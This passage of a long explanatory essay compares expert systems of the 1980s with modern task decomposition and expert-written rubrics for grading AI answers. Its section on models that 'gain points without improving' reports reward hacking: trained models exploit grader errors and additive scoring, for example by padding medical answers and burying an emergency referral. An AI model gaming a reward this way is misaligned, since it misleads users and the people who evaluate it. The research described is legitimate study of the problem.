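6. What was the placebo? The model compares paragraphs in pairs to find the most relevant ones, then answers from several of them together.

Accuracy rose to 98% on whether there was a placebo and 65% on what the placebo was. But the answer in step 3 is wrong, since the bottles were identical. The traces from other trials had the same problem. Whenever the model identified a placebo group, it then found that participants might be able to tell the placebo from the treatment, and ended with "unclear". Steps 1 to 3 therefore contributed almost nothing, and nearly all the improvement in classification came from checking each paragraph.

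Reppert and colleagues also tried three keyword rules, applied in order. If the paper contains a term like "open-label", there was no placebo. Otherwise, if it contains a word like "placebo", there was one. If it contains neither, there wasn't. These rules were right 94% of the time, so a tiny rule base could do the yes-or-no task about as well as the decomposition. When the task was to describe the placebo, they were right only 10% of the time.

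| Task | Answers tested | First version | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Reporting how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about papers on language processing (QASPER) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The fixes for the other two tasks were simpler. The researchers let the model answer from several paragraphs instead of one, and showed it examples of experts' answers. Before it saw the examples, the model might answer only that participants' compliance was "good". Afterwards, its answer included their average intake of the supplement, about 400 kcal a day. The model learned from the examples how much detail to include, without anybody stating a rule. The examples accounted for 9 of the 17 points gained on the treatment question and 14 of the 31 on QASPER.

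The table compares good decompositions with a crude one, so it doesn't show how much splitting the task helps compared with not splitting it. Reppert and colleagues also gave the model as much of each paper as would fit and asked it about the placebo directly. It scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on what the placebo was. But text-davinci-002 could handle only about 3,000 words at a time, including its answer, so the whole paper often didn't fit. The researchers thought their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. Current models can process a whole paper at once, so they need that help less.

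### How the repairs compare with debugging an expert system

TEIRESIAS helped the expert trace a wrong answer from MYCIN back to the rule behind it, and ICE does much the same for a decomposition. Repairs to a decomposition can apply to more cases, though, because the model uses its own understanding in each subtask. The method developed for the treatment question also worked on QASPER, which has different questions on a different subject, whereas PUFF needed its own rules.

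Repairs still made some other errors more common. On the treatment question, the number of wrong answers fell from 64 to 40, mainly because the model wrongly reported less often that the paper didn't mention the matter. But the opposite mistake rose from 6 cases to 12, and answers containing irrelevant details rose from 1 to 6.

The traces also reveal less than MYCIN's rules. TEIRESIAS could display the exact condition that had failed. ICE can show that the model gave a wrong answer in step 3, along with any reasoning it wrote down, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

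A more serious limitation is that Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers. Two hired workers wrote an answer for each question, and a trusted member of Ought's staff usually had to change it substantially. Without these answers, the researchers would not have known which traces to read. Designers won't have such answers for work that nobody can judge as a whole.

### Knowledge that needs a cue

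One objection to factored cognition is that people recall much of what they know only when something reminds them of it. A surveyor may not think of a leaking pipe until she notices a washing machine beside the damp patch. If she has only a moisture reading to check, she will approve it, and the person who later sees a photograph of the room may know nothing about pipes. R1's experts likewise remembered missing conditions when they saw a bad layout. A worker who sees only one fragment may never see anything that looks wrong.

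The film-review experiment fits this objection well. The participants would probably have doubted the claim about high-school activists if they had read that one of the activists was a college graduate. The relay is weaker evidence for the objection, because its players could open all the notes and code, so they had the cues but lacked the time to use them.

The usual reply is that a designer can choose subtasks that supply the cues, either by showing every worker the whole case or by asking directly for anything that might change the answer.

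Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, tested the first way on maths problems, using 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of 1 to 24 billion parameters. In their main test, the model works in four stages, and the first lists the quantities in the problem and what it asks for. Each later stage receives only the output of the stage before. In a second version, the later stages also see the original problem. These are the results for four of the models on 200 problems from MATH-500, a standard set; the last three are the newest that Bu and colleagues tested:

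| Model | Undivided | Four stages, problem shown each time | Four stages, previous output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.5% | 55.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.5% | 82.0% | 45.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 78.0% | 55.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 71.0% | 65.5% | 55.5% |

Workers who see only what an earlier worker passed on can evidently lose a great deal, and showing them the whole problem recovers most of the loss. With the whole problem shown, splitting lowers the three newest models' scores by only 3.5 to 5.5 points. Showing half of the problem recovered almost nothing. When only one later stage could see the problem again, this helped only if that stage came after the information was lost. On all seven models tested this way with MATH-500, showing the problem to the stage before the loss was slightly worse than showing it to no later stage.

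Bu and colleagues' results also support asking directly. When they told the stage that listed quantities to include "every relationship stated between them", the loss shrank for all nine models tested on MATH-500. For Gemma 3 12B, it fell from 36.5 points to 7. But whoever writes such an instruction has to know what the list would otherwise leave out. Step 3 of the placebo decomposition also asked about an exception, but the model used at the time answered so badly that the question hurt that line of reasoning more than it helped.

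Showing workers the whole case is the better reply, because it can also remind them of exceptions the designer never thought of. This takes little effort when the case is a maths problem or a blood test. With the insurer's report, it would defeat the purpose, because human checkers can't all read 300 pages to check one reading. A model can read the report before each subtask, but then people have to trust that it didn't miss the relevant parts.

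### What current models gain from splitting

Maths problems include all the information needed to solve them, which is seldom true of expert work. Two studies from 2026 tested a task closer to Ought's, extracting data from scientific papers, with opposite results.

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, used 90 papers on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. Researchers had already extracted the data by hand. A single record might combine the yield of a pea and barley mixture, the yields of peas and barley grown separately under comparable conditions, and units from a footnote. Six open-weight models tried the task in three ways:

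- A single prompt asked for all the records.
- In a staged workflow, one step tagged the relevant passages and the next built records from them.
- A group of AI agents planned the work, tagged the evidence and refined the records.

The single prompt performed best and most consistently, though its average score was only 0.577 out of 1. Lu and colleagues had warned that extra stages can lose context and pass on errors, and some agent designs they tried and dropped had often accumulated mistakes. But some of the agents' disadvantage came from returning no records in 190 of 540 runs, compared with 117 for the single prompt. An empty result is weak evidence of how well a model reads.

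*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) reports the opposite for one cancer trial. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to fill in 12 rows of results from the published paper. When it did this in one go, eight rows contained errors and two were missing. A system that divided the work among several agents, using the same model, got everything right. The system's developers chose this one table to illustrate how undivided extraction fails, so it is weak evidence about how often splitting helps.

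The two systems also split the work differently. In Lu and colleagues' workflow, the second step built records from the passages the first had tagged, so a tagging error could make the record wrong. The clinical-trial system retrieved relevant text from the publications as it extracted the data. Bu and colleagues' results suggest that returning to the source matters a lot, though Gemini is also a much stronger model than the six Lu and colleagues used.

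The clinical-trial system may help more with checking. It marks results in which it has low or medium confidence, typically no more than 10% of the data, so that a person can look at those first. This saves a lot of reading if the unmarked results are right, but nothing prompts the reviewer to look at errors the system made with high confidence.

So splitting a task seems to make current models somewhat less accurate unless each step can go back to the source, and even then it doesn't reliably beat a single undivided attempt. That small loss could be worth accepting if people found more mistakes in divided work, but Bu et al. and Lu et al. scored only the answers and didn't test this. Ought's film-review experiment tested whether people could check an argument in pieces, and they often didn't notice what had been left out.

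Designing subtasks may also remain harder than doing them. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), a surrounding program narrowed each task before giving it to a model. On four of the five tasks, a model with half a billion parameters then did as well as the strongest commercial models. The fifth task was to name an unlabelled shape from a description of its features, and scores ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The small models' scores appear to be out of nine, so the exact differences mean little. But naming was the only task on which more capable models did better, and a person normally writes those labels before the other four tasks can begin.

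## Expert-written rubrics for grading AI answers

When Ought's researchers split up the reading of a clinical trial, they had the right answers to check against. Medical advice and research plans have no single right answer, so AI developers now pay specialists to write rubrics for grading them. A rubric is a list of criteria that are scored separately. Developers use the scores to test models and, increasingly, to train them.

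### From criteria to a score

*Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks for testing models, describes one way to write a rubric. A language model first drafts criteria. An expert, often the one who set the task, turns the draft into a list of statements, usually 15 to 40, each of which must be plainly true or false of an answer. The expert also weights each statement from 1 to 10. At least one other expert in the field then reviews the list and sends back anything that falls short.

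Suppose the surveyor writes a short rubric for a householder who asks what to do about a damp patch on her ground-floor wall. Two models answer the question:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to check for a leaking pipe before paying for any work | +8 | Yes | No |
| Says to check whether the soil outside is higher than the damp-proof course | +6 | No | Yes |
| Explains what a damp-proof course does | +3 | No | Yes |
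| Suggests measuring the patch again in a month | +3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends injecting the wall with chemicals before anyone has found the cause | −7 | No | Yes |

The grader is usually another language model. It reads the question, the answer and a criterion, and decides whether the criterion holds. A program then adds up the points and divides by the most that any answer could earn:

score = points earned ÷ sum of the positive points

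The positive points total 20, so answer A scores 8/20, or 40%, and answer B scores (6 + 3 + 3 − 7)/20, or 25%. An answer that only recommended the injection would score −35%. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the medical test HealthBench uses this formula with weights from −10 to 10. It then averages the scores over all conversations and counts a negative average as zero.

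Answer A should win, because a leaking pipe would make the other work pointless. But it wins only because the surveyor thought to include a criterion about the injection. Without that criterion, Answer B would score 60% even though it never mentions pipes.

### HealthBench and the limits of agreement

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own criteria written by physicians (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Health-SCORE* (2026) says the work took 262 physicians 11 months. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which tested Google's AI summaries on 3,474 of the conversations, counted 35,028 criteria specific to a single conversation, plus some that many conversations share. The median conversation had 12 criteria. The physicians therefore wrote more than five times as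 many criteria in under a year as R1 had rules in 1987.

They could work so fast partly because most criteria apply to a single conversation. A MYCIN rule had to hold for every future patient and could interfere with other rules. A physician who writes "tells the parent to take the baby to hospital today" knows which baby it is about, and only has to anticipate the different answers a model might give. This removes much of the brittleness that unfamiliar cases caused.

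To test how well a model could apply the criteria, OpenAI had physicians grade answers against 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts and reported that OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores a little under 0.5. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on 3,000 of the graded answers and got 0.707. Physicians agreed with the model 55 to 75% of the time, depending on the topic, and with one another over the same range.

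So the grader was about as good as a physician, but physicians often disagreed with each other. They gave different verdicts on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. Some physicians being harsher than others explains little of this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

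This disagreement doesn't match any of the three old difficulties, because the physicians had the criterion in front of them, the cases were ordinary, and nothing had changed since the criterion was written. It is more like the MYCIN trial, where specialists also often disagreed about the same prescription. The test covers only 34 shared criteria, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations.

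### PaperBench's tree of small checks

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) took decomposition much further. An AI agent reads a machine-learning paper and has to repeat its experiments from scratch, without seeing the original code. The team at OpenAI wrote a tree-shaped rubric for each of 20 papers. The top statement in one tree is that the agent has reproduced the paper. A statement a few levels down is that the agent has built a particular network, and one below that is that the network sorts its input rewards into 32 bins in a specified way.

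The team kept splitting statements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes, about the time Ought had planned to give its workers. This produced 8,316 statements at the ends of the branches. A grading model passes or fails each one, and every statement higher up gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

The grading model also receives the paper, related parts of the rubric and the most relevant files, so it doesn't judge a fragment in isolation. OpenAI's o3-mini, used as the grader, achieved an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades. Grading an attempt this way cost about $66, while a human expert needs tens of hours to grade one.

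Writing the trees was the slow part, as each took several weeks and the help of one of the paper's authors. The authors also had to supply clarifications missing from the published paper, which fits Buchanan's observation that expert knowledge often isn't in print. This is a mild case of the difficulty experts have in stating what they know, because the authors could usually answer once asked. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality, and the models of the time couldn't write reliable ones alone.

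The tree relies on the assumption that if all the statements below a point hold, the one above it holds too. This is more reasonable for software experiments than for most expert work, because people designed the parts of the software to fit together, as they did with the parts of DEC's computers. Even so, the small checks aren't interchangeable. In a cheaper version of the test, the grader reads the code but doesn't see whether it runs. For one model, OpenAI's o1, scores on this version correlated only weakly with scores on the full test (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

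### Comparing whole pieces of work in GDPval

For its main measure, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has experts rank work instead of scoring it against criteria. It includes 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models. Each comparison took over an hour.

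These experts gave their reasons afterwards and never had to say in advance what good work looks like. The team sorted these reasons and found, for instance, that GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors. Djerassi, too, said more when he had a finished result in front of him.

The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. HealthBench's physicians agreed with one another at a similar rate, so splitting a judgment into parts doesn't obviously make experts more consistent, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

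GDPval avoids the need to state criteria, but its experts must be able to judge the whole piece of work, and nobody can do that with the insurer's 300-page report. It also leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, so it can't show whether comparing whole pieces of work captures the knowledge that is hardest to write down.

### Where criteria and overall judgments part

In *EuroExec* (2026), experts judged models' advice on European business decisions directly and also graded it against a checklist of requirements written by whoever had set the question. Agreement between the checklist results and the direct judgments was 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement between different experts was only 0.34 on direct judgments and 0.43 on the checklist.

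So the checklist made experts slightly more consistent and captured more of their judgment than one might expect. But an expert who liked an answer may have graded it more generously on the checklist, which would inflate the 0.67. The remaining gap could come from knowledge that the question's author didn't state, or from a difference of opinion between the author and the expert.

*BankerToolBench* (2026) found similar results with investment bankers, who chose between two pieces of AI work without knowing which models had produced them. Their choices matched the rubric scores extremely well for a pair of models whose scores were usually far apart. In a second comparison, the scores matched the bankers' views on accuracy much better than their views on formatting. Senior bankers had deliberately given formatting little weight, so this gap doesn't reflect a failure to put knowledge into words.

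Experts may also leave things out until they see a draft of the rubric. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 drafted task descriptions and rubrics from the replies. The scientists then made 112 edits across 15 problems, about seven per problem. Some edits may only have corrected the model's misreadings, but any that added a condition would fit the old pattern of experts saying more once they have something to correct.

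*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) found that an AI grader and instructors agreed best on well-defined skills in physics exams, such as converting between two ways of writing a vector. Both people and the AI were less consistent on criteria that required them to weigh several parts of a student's reasoning together. Such a criterion names the expert's judgment without explaining it, so this is another example of knowledge that experts find hard to state.

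Two other findings don't match any of the old difficulties:

- **Graders misread answers.** In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts judged that an answer completely covered a criterion 12.3% of the time, while the small model GPT-4.1-mini did so 26.0% of the time. An expert system could have a bad rule about 80 centimetres, but its engine never misjudged whether 80 was less than 100.
- **Experts write faulty criteria.** *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports confirmed errors in experts' rubrics for financial research. Three analysts compared these rubrics with model-generated ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones overall. The analysts worked in-house, and they chose the rubric they would rather grade with, which may not be the one that best identifies good answers.

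### Models that gain points without improving

Flaws in a rubric matter much more when it is used to train a model than when it is used to test one. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If some answers score well without being good, the model will tend to produce more of them, which researchers call reward hacking.

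Mahmoud and colleagues separated two ways this can happen, one of which is through the grader's mistakes. They trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had three stronger models check its verdicts. Early in training, all three rejected the grader's verdict on 39% of the criteria for which the small model had newly gained credit. By the end, they rejected it on 65%. The grader had often given credit for a two-part criterion when the answer satisfied only one part. With a stronger grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

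The other way is through the rubric itself. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges given the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for concision and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for being correct or for leaving something out. The rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench were better balanced, at 76% and 23%.

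Mahmoud and colleagues thought this imbalance might explain the decline. A surveyor can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. The criteria are brittle in the same way as expert systems, because they work for the kinds of answer their writers had in mind and fail on others. Rubrics also face a new pressure, since AI models can adapt their answers to the criteria, whereas patients' symptoms didn't change in response to MYCIN's rules.

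*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests that adding up points is another cause. In its experiments, a model with 4 billion parameters was trained on medical rubrics in several ways, then scored on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and its consensus criteria, which include whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| What the training rewarded | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
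|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate criteria, points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score after reading the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the training added up separate points, the model gained 5.5 points on the conversation-specific criteria and lost 28.1 on the consensus criteria. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation, one of which required it not to bury the referral in a long text.

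Editing the untrained model's answers showed why this raised the reward. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important advice took away only 0.9. Answer B to the damp question could likewise make up for ignoring the pipe by naming other relevant items. INTERNIST-1 also made errors by adding up points that should have been considered together. This flaw in combining scores is separate from the three old difficulties, because it can occur even when every criterion is correct, within its range and up to date.

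The two middle approaches used the same wording for the criteria as the additive one, so the improvement must come from how the training combined them. A single overall score did about as well as the more elaborate groups, which weakens the case for scoring each piece separately. None of these changes brought the model close to its original score on the consensus criteria. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) also found that total scores rose while some components fell.

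Requiring every criterion to hold has its own drawback, because good work can fail. Lee and colleagues did this in their main measure, and none of 135 papers by AI agents passed. Many had serious faults, such as claims about experiments that the agent never ran. But if a rubric has 50 criteria and the grader judges each correctly 98% of the time, a perfect paper passes only 36% of the time. Ought's film-review procedure, which also required every step to pass, rejected many true claims.

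The evidence of reward hacking has limits. Models did all the judging in both studies. Both also trained small models on rubrics generated by other models, and rubrics written by specialists might be less prone to reward hacking. The damage also varied by field. In creative and other writing, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on added-up points improved the answers, and judges without a rubric agreed.

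*InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' conversations, adjusts its scores for answer length. This adjustment may make test results fairer, but the table gives little reason to think that shorter answers alone would fix the training.

### Rubrics that change during training

A criterion also stops being useful once every answer satisfies it, because it no longer helps distinguish the model's better answers from its worse ones. *RARE* (2026) counted the criteria on which all eight of a model's sampled answers got full marks, and found that the count rose faster late in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, concludes that this inevitably happens with fixed rubrics, and describes several methods for replacing such criteria or making them harder to satisfy as the model improves.

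The *RARE* experiments tested one revision at a time. Two copies of a model started from the same point and trained for 20 more steps on the same data, one with the original rubric and the other with a revised version. The revised rubric led to higher scores in all three video styles tested.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds new criteria by comparing the current model's answers with those of a reference model. The method beat fixed rubrics by up to 8% on several tests. As with ripple-down rules, comparing two cases reveals conditions that nobody had thought to write down.

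These rubrics need upkeep, as R1's rules did when DEC's products changed. Here the cause is the model, which can change enough during training to make a criterion useless within days. The repairs should be easier than R1's, because a criterion in one question's rubric doesn't supply conclusions to the rubrics for other questions. Changing it therefore can't set off the kind of chain that the new adaptor caused in R1. When a rubric is used for testing rather than training, revising it means this year's scores can't be compared with last year's.

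If models write the new criteria, experts spend less time on upkeep. But the rubric may then include criteria that no expert has agreed matter, and it could drift away from the judgment it was meant to capture.

### The BC Protocol

Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *BC Protocol* that specialists should talk through their reasoning instead of filling in somebody else's categories. Their method pairs a domain expert with a partner who acts as the knowledge engineer, and the two discuss one of the expert's decisions aloud as equals. When the expert skips a step, the partner asks about it, and sometimes changes an unstated assumption to see whether the conclusion still holds. The partner also decides when to stop, because experts tend to stop once the answer seems obvious to them. The edited transcript keeps the hesitations and changes of mind, and is used as training material for a language model.

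Zou and Xu give two reasons why this could succeed where the knowledge engineers of the 1980s struggled. Language models learn from ordinary language, so nobody has to express a judgment as if-then rules. Models can also apply what they learn to open-ended situations where expert systems were brittle.

To test the method, Xu, as the expert, wrote down his reasoning about 20 questions of storytelling, mostly in detective fiction. He also discussed the same questions with Zou. Three language models then rated both sets from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which:

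| Quality | Dialogue | Expert writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated premises put into words | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Testing of alternative assumptions | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 |

Only the differences in naturalness and information density were statistically significant. The difference in naturalness is very large but not very informative, because people hesitate and correct themselves when they talk but edit this out when they write. A recording of the expert talking alone might have scored well too. The measure closest to the knowledge acquisition bottleneck is whether the expert put unstated premises into words, and the dialogue made no significant difference to that. Zou and Xu suggest that the raters may have counted a technical term as a premise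 put into words, or that the partner needed more training in what to ask.

The experiment can't support the claim about if-then rules, because both sets of texts were in ordinary language. Zou and Xu didn't compare either set with rules or train a model on either. They also report that small models trained on about a hundred of these dialogues tend to answer in dialogue form even when asked for prose. They recommend adding rewritten versions to the training material, so the transcripts aren't always usable as they are.

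Other evidence makes part of the claim plausible, namely that ordinary language removes much of the work of encoding what an expert has said. A HealthBench grader can apply a criterion about burying advice in a long text, which an engine like MYCIN's could not have done. GPT-4o inferred tutors' decision steps from their replies, and those steps were useful as plain English advice.

But experts left things out even before anyone encoded their knowledge. McDermott's experts described their work in English and still forgot conditions, and Clancey's physicians couldn't explain some of their own rules in any form. Scoring answers also brings back if-then rules. The surveyor's last criterion amounts to "if the answer recommends injecting the wall before anyone has found the cause, subtract 7 points."

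Zou and Xu accept that the skill of asking the right question is itself tacit, so they rely on choosing the right partner instead of writing a script. They have no standard test for finding such a partner, and they have tried the approach only with each other.

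## Why expert systems declined and which causes apply to subtasks

Zou and Xu blame the if-then form of the rules for the failures of expert systems in the 1980s. If they are right, graders that can read plain English already avoid most of the problem. Others who built, studied or criticised expert systems blame the nature of expertise, the way knowledge engineers organised what experts told them, or the companies that were meant to use the programs. These explanations lead to different predictions about checkable subtasks.

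The decline was mostly commercial. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, notes that many vendors failed and that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth of that size. But *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use, nearly all in papers from 1986 or later.

### Expertise that isn't made of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, both of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that experts can't state their rules because they no longer use any. Their argument rests on a description of how people acquire a skill. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, summarises the stages, which go roughly like this for someone learning to drive:

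1. A novice changes gear at 10 miles an hour because the instructor said so.
2. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, a cue that experience teaches and that is hard to define.
3. A competent driver notices more than she can attend to, so she picks a goal and concentrates on whatever bears on it.
4. A proficient driver feels that she is entering a wet bend too fast, then works out whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator.
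5. An expert slows down without working anything out.

The instructor begins by breaking the task into features that a beginner can recognise without the skill, such as the speedometer reading. A knowledge engineer does much the same. If the Dreyfus brothers are right, an expert asked for rules falls back on the ones she learned as a beginner, and a program that follows them will perform well below her.

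The stages describe what learning is like for the learner, so they are better evidence about how experts think than about what a program can do, since a program could match an expert by other means. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus nevertheless claimed that rule-based systems cannot capture expertise, and medical expertise in particular, because it consists of immediate, unreflective responses to situations. MYCIN's blinded trial counts against this, because its few hundred rules did about as well as Stanford's specialists. The trial leaves open a narrower claim, that rules cannot capture the initial examination, where intuition may matter most, because somebody had already examined each patient and written the summary.

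Hubert Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, suggested that expertise may amount to a massive number of special cases, so that extracting rules would never end. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could challenge a good amateur after 35 years of work but could not match an expert. By 1998, a computer had already beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Brad Allen recalled that chess programs reached this level by combining rule-based reasoning in some areas with very powerful search, so nobody had to finish writing down what grandmasters know. A stalled attempt to write down an expert's knowledge is therefore a poor guide to what a program can achieve.

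The brothers' account predicts that experts will have trouble with checkable subtasks that leave out the situation. The surveyor would do badly if asked to approve a moisture reading without seeing the room. She should do much better if shown a photograph of the whole room and asked where the water comes from, because she can answer that in her usual way.

### From "never written down" to "cannot be written down"

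In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that tacit knowledge cannot be written down, even in principle. His main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Each variable changes continuously with the others. Cheng concludes that no list of if-then rules, however long, could capture the skill.

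The sociologist Harry Collins had offered a less drastic explanation for bodily skills such as riding a bicycle. He thought that people could in principle explain the physics completely, but couldn't calculate fast enough to use it while riding. Cheng rejects this kind of explanation because scientists and engineers spent decades on expert systems and, in his view, did not fail for lack of effort. He also offers a proof by contradiction about large language models:

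1. Suppose that a set of human-readable rules fully describes what a language model does.
2. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
3. History has shown that expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules can exist.

The proof uses "expert system" in two senses. In step 2 it means any readable set of rules that anyone could write, but the history in step 3 covers only the programs that people built. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that R1 was the fourth attempt to automate DEC's configuration work. After the third attempt failed, the same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion that no program would ever do that work.

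Cheng's point about continuous variables doesn't close the gap. Engineers routinely write equations for variables that depend on one another, and an autopilot uses such equations to fly an aircraft. Cheng counts formulas among the "discrete" tools that always lose some information. They may lose some, but a rule only has to be accurate enough for the decision. The surveyor can tell rising damp from a leak without knowing the height of the patch to a fraction of a millimetre.

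A language model is a long list of digitally stored numbers with instructions for doing arithmetic on them, so a complete discrete description of it already exists. People can't understand that description because it is enormous and the numbers aren't labeled with what they mean. Cheng might answer that only readable rules count, but then much of the obstacle is size, the sort of explanation he set out to replace.

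His claim about what people have managed in practice is better supported. Nobody has written readable rules that can hold a conversation as well as a language model, and Cyc did not come close after decades of work. If rules would take too much work to write before a project's deadline, it makes no difference to that project whether they could ever be written. It does matter for a prediction, because the amount of work required can fall.

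The parable also illustrates that a judgment splits badly when the right answer to one part depends on another. A reviewer asked to approve Cook Ding's wrist angle by itself could not answer sensibly, because the right angle depends on the force. The same problem can arise even when people can write down all the rules. In Shapiro's easier chess endgame, Black could answer either of two threats but not both, because Black had only one move.

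### Knowledge organised at the wrong level

Some builders thought the knowledge was available but their colleagues had asked for it in the wrong form. *AI memories*, an industry recollection from Software Memories, attributes the failure partly to the assumption that the necessary rules already existed in experts' heads. Bobrow and his co-authors likewise wrote that an engineer cannot just "extract" knowledge, but has to structure it to cover the whole range of expected cases and decide where it stops applying.

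Bobrow and colleagues describe how this worked for Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper path inside a copier. Before anyone wrote code, the team produced a document of more than 20 pages, with over 100 pages of appendixes, that set out the stages of a design and how they depended on one another. The experts corrected it, and then the knowledge engineers tried to solve new design problems by following it exactly. This exposed knowledge the experts had been applying without mentioning.

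Joost Breuker and Bob Wielinga of the University of Amsterdam turned this idea into a general method called KADS, which they began developing in European research projects in the early 1980s. Clancey's analysis of MYCIN had shown how much a flat list of rules can hide. In KADS, the engineer first builds a model that separates the facts of the field, the kinds of inference the expert makes with them, and the order of those inferences. The engineer chooses rules or some other way to program the model only after building it.

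The kinds of inference recur across fields. In 1985, Clancey described a pattern that he called heuristic classification, which has three steps:

| Step | Meningitis | Damp wall |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the data in broader terms | A very low white cell count makes the patient a compromised host | A patch that stops at 80 centimetres on the lowest floor is a low patch |
| Match this to a broad category of cause | Compromised hosts can get infections from unusual bacteria | Low patches often come from ground water |
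| Narrow the category down | Other findings point to *E. coli* | High soil outside suggests that water is getting past the damp-proof course |

A pattern like this is a reusable problem-solving method. The engineer can take it to a new field and know what to ask for. It also makes some gaps easier to find. The second row for the damp wall has only one category, so the engineer should next ask what else causes a low patch, and the surveyor has a good chance of mentioning pipes.

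If poor modelling was the main cause of the decline, people who split up judgments today can avoid much of the problem. They can choose subtasks by the job each one does in the reasoning, reuse a good decomposition elsewhere, and have an outsider follow it literally before they rely on it. Ought's method for reading clinical trials carried over to questions about language-processing papers, which fits this prediction.

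However, there is little evidence that better modelling solved the old problem. Neale (1988) reviewed the field's techniques in *First generation expert systems* and welcomed the move to models that describe what an expert knows separately from how a program encodes it. But he found that no project had yet produced a complete and sound method. Vlaanderen (1990) described about 30 systems for acquiring knowledge, including KADS, in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, and wrote that acquisition still seemed to be a bottleneck. Her survey stopped in April 1989, which is early for KADS. Even a perfect model would have needed new facts whenever the products or the medicine changed.

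### Managers, maintainers and simpler programs

Gill has the best evidence about what happened to individual systems. He used a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and found out by telephone what had become of an important subset of them by 1992. About a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse. According to Gill, this was generally because users hadn't accepted them, developers had left, the company had struggled to move from development to maintenance, or its priorities had changed, and not because the systems had failed technically or economically.

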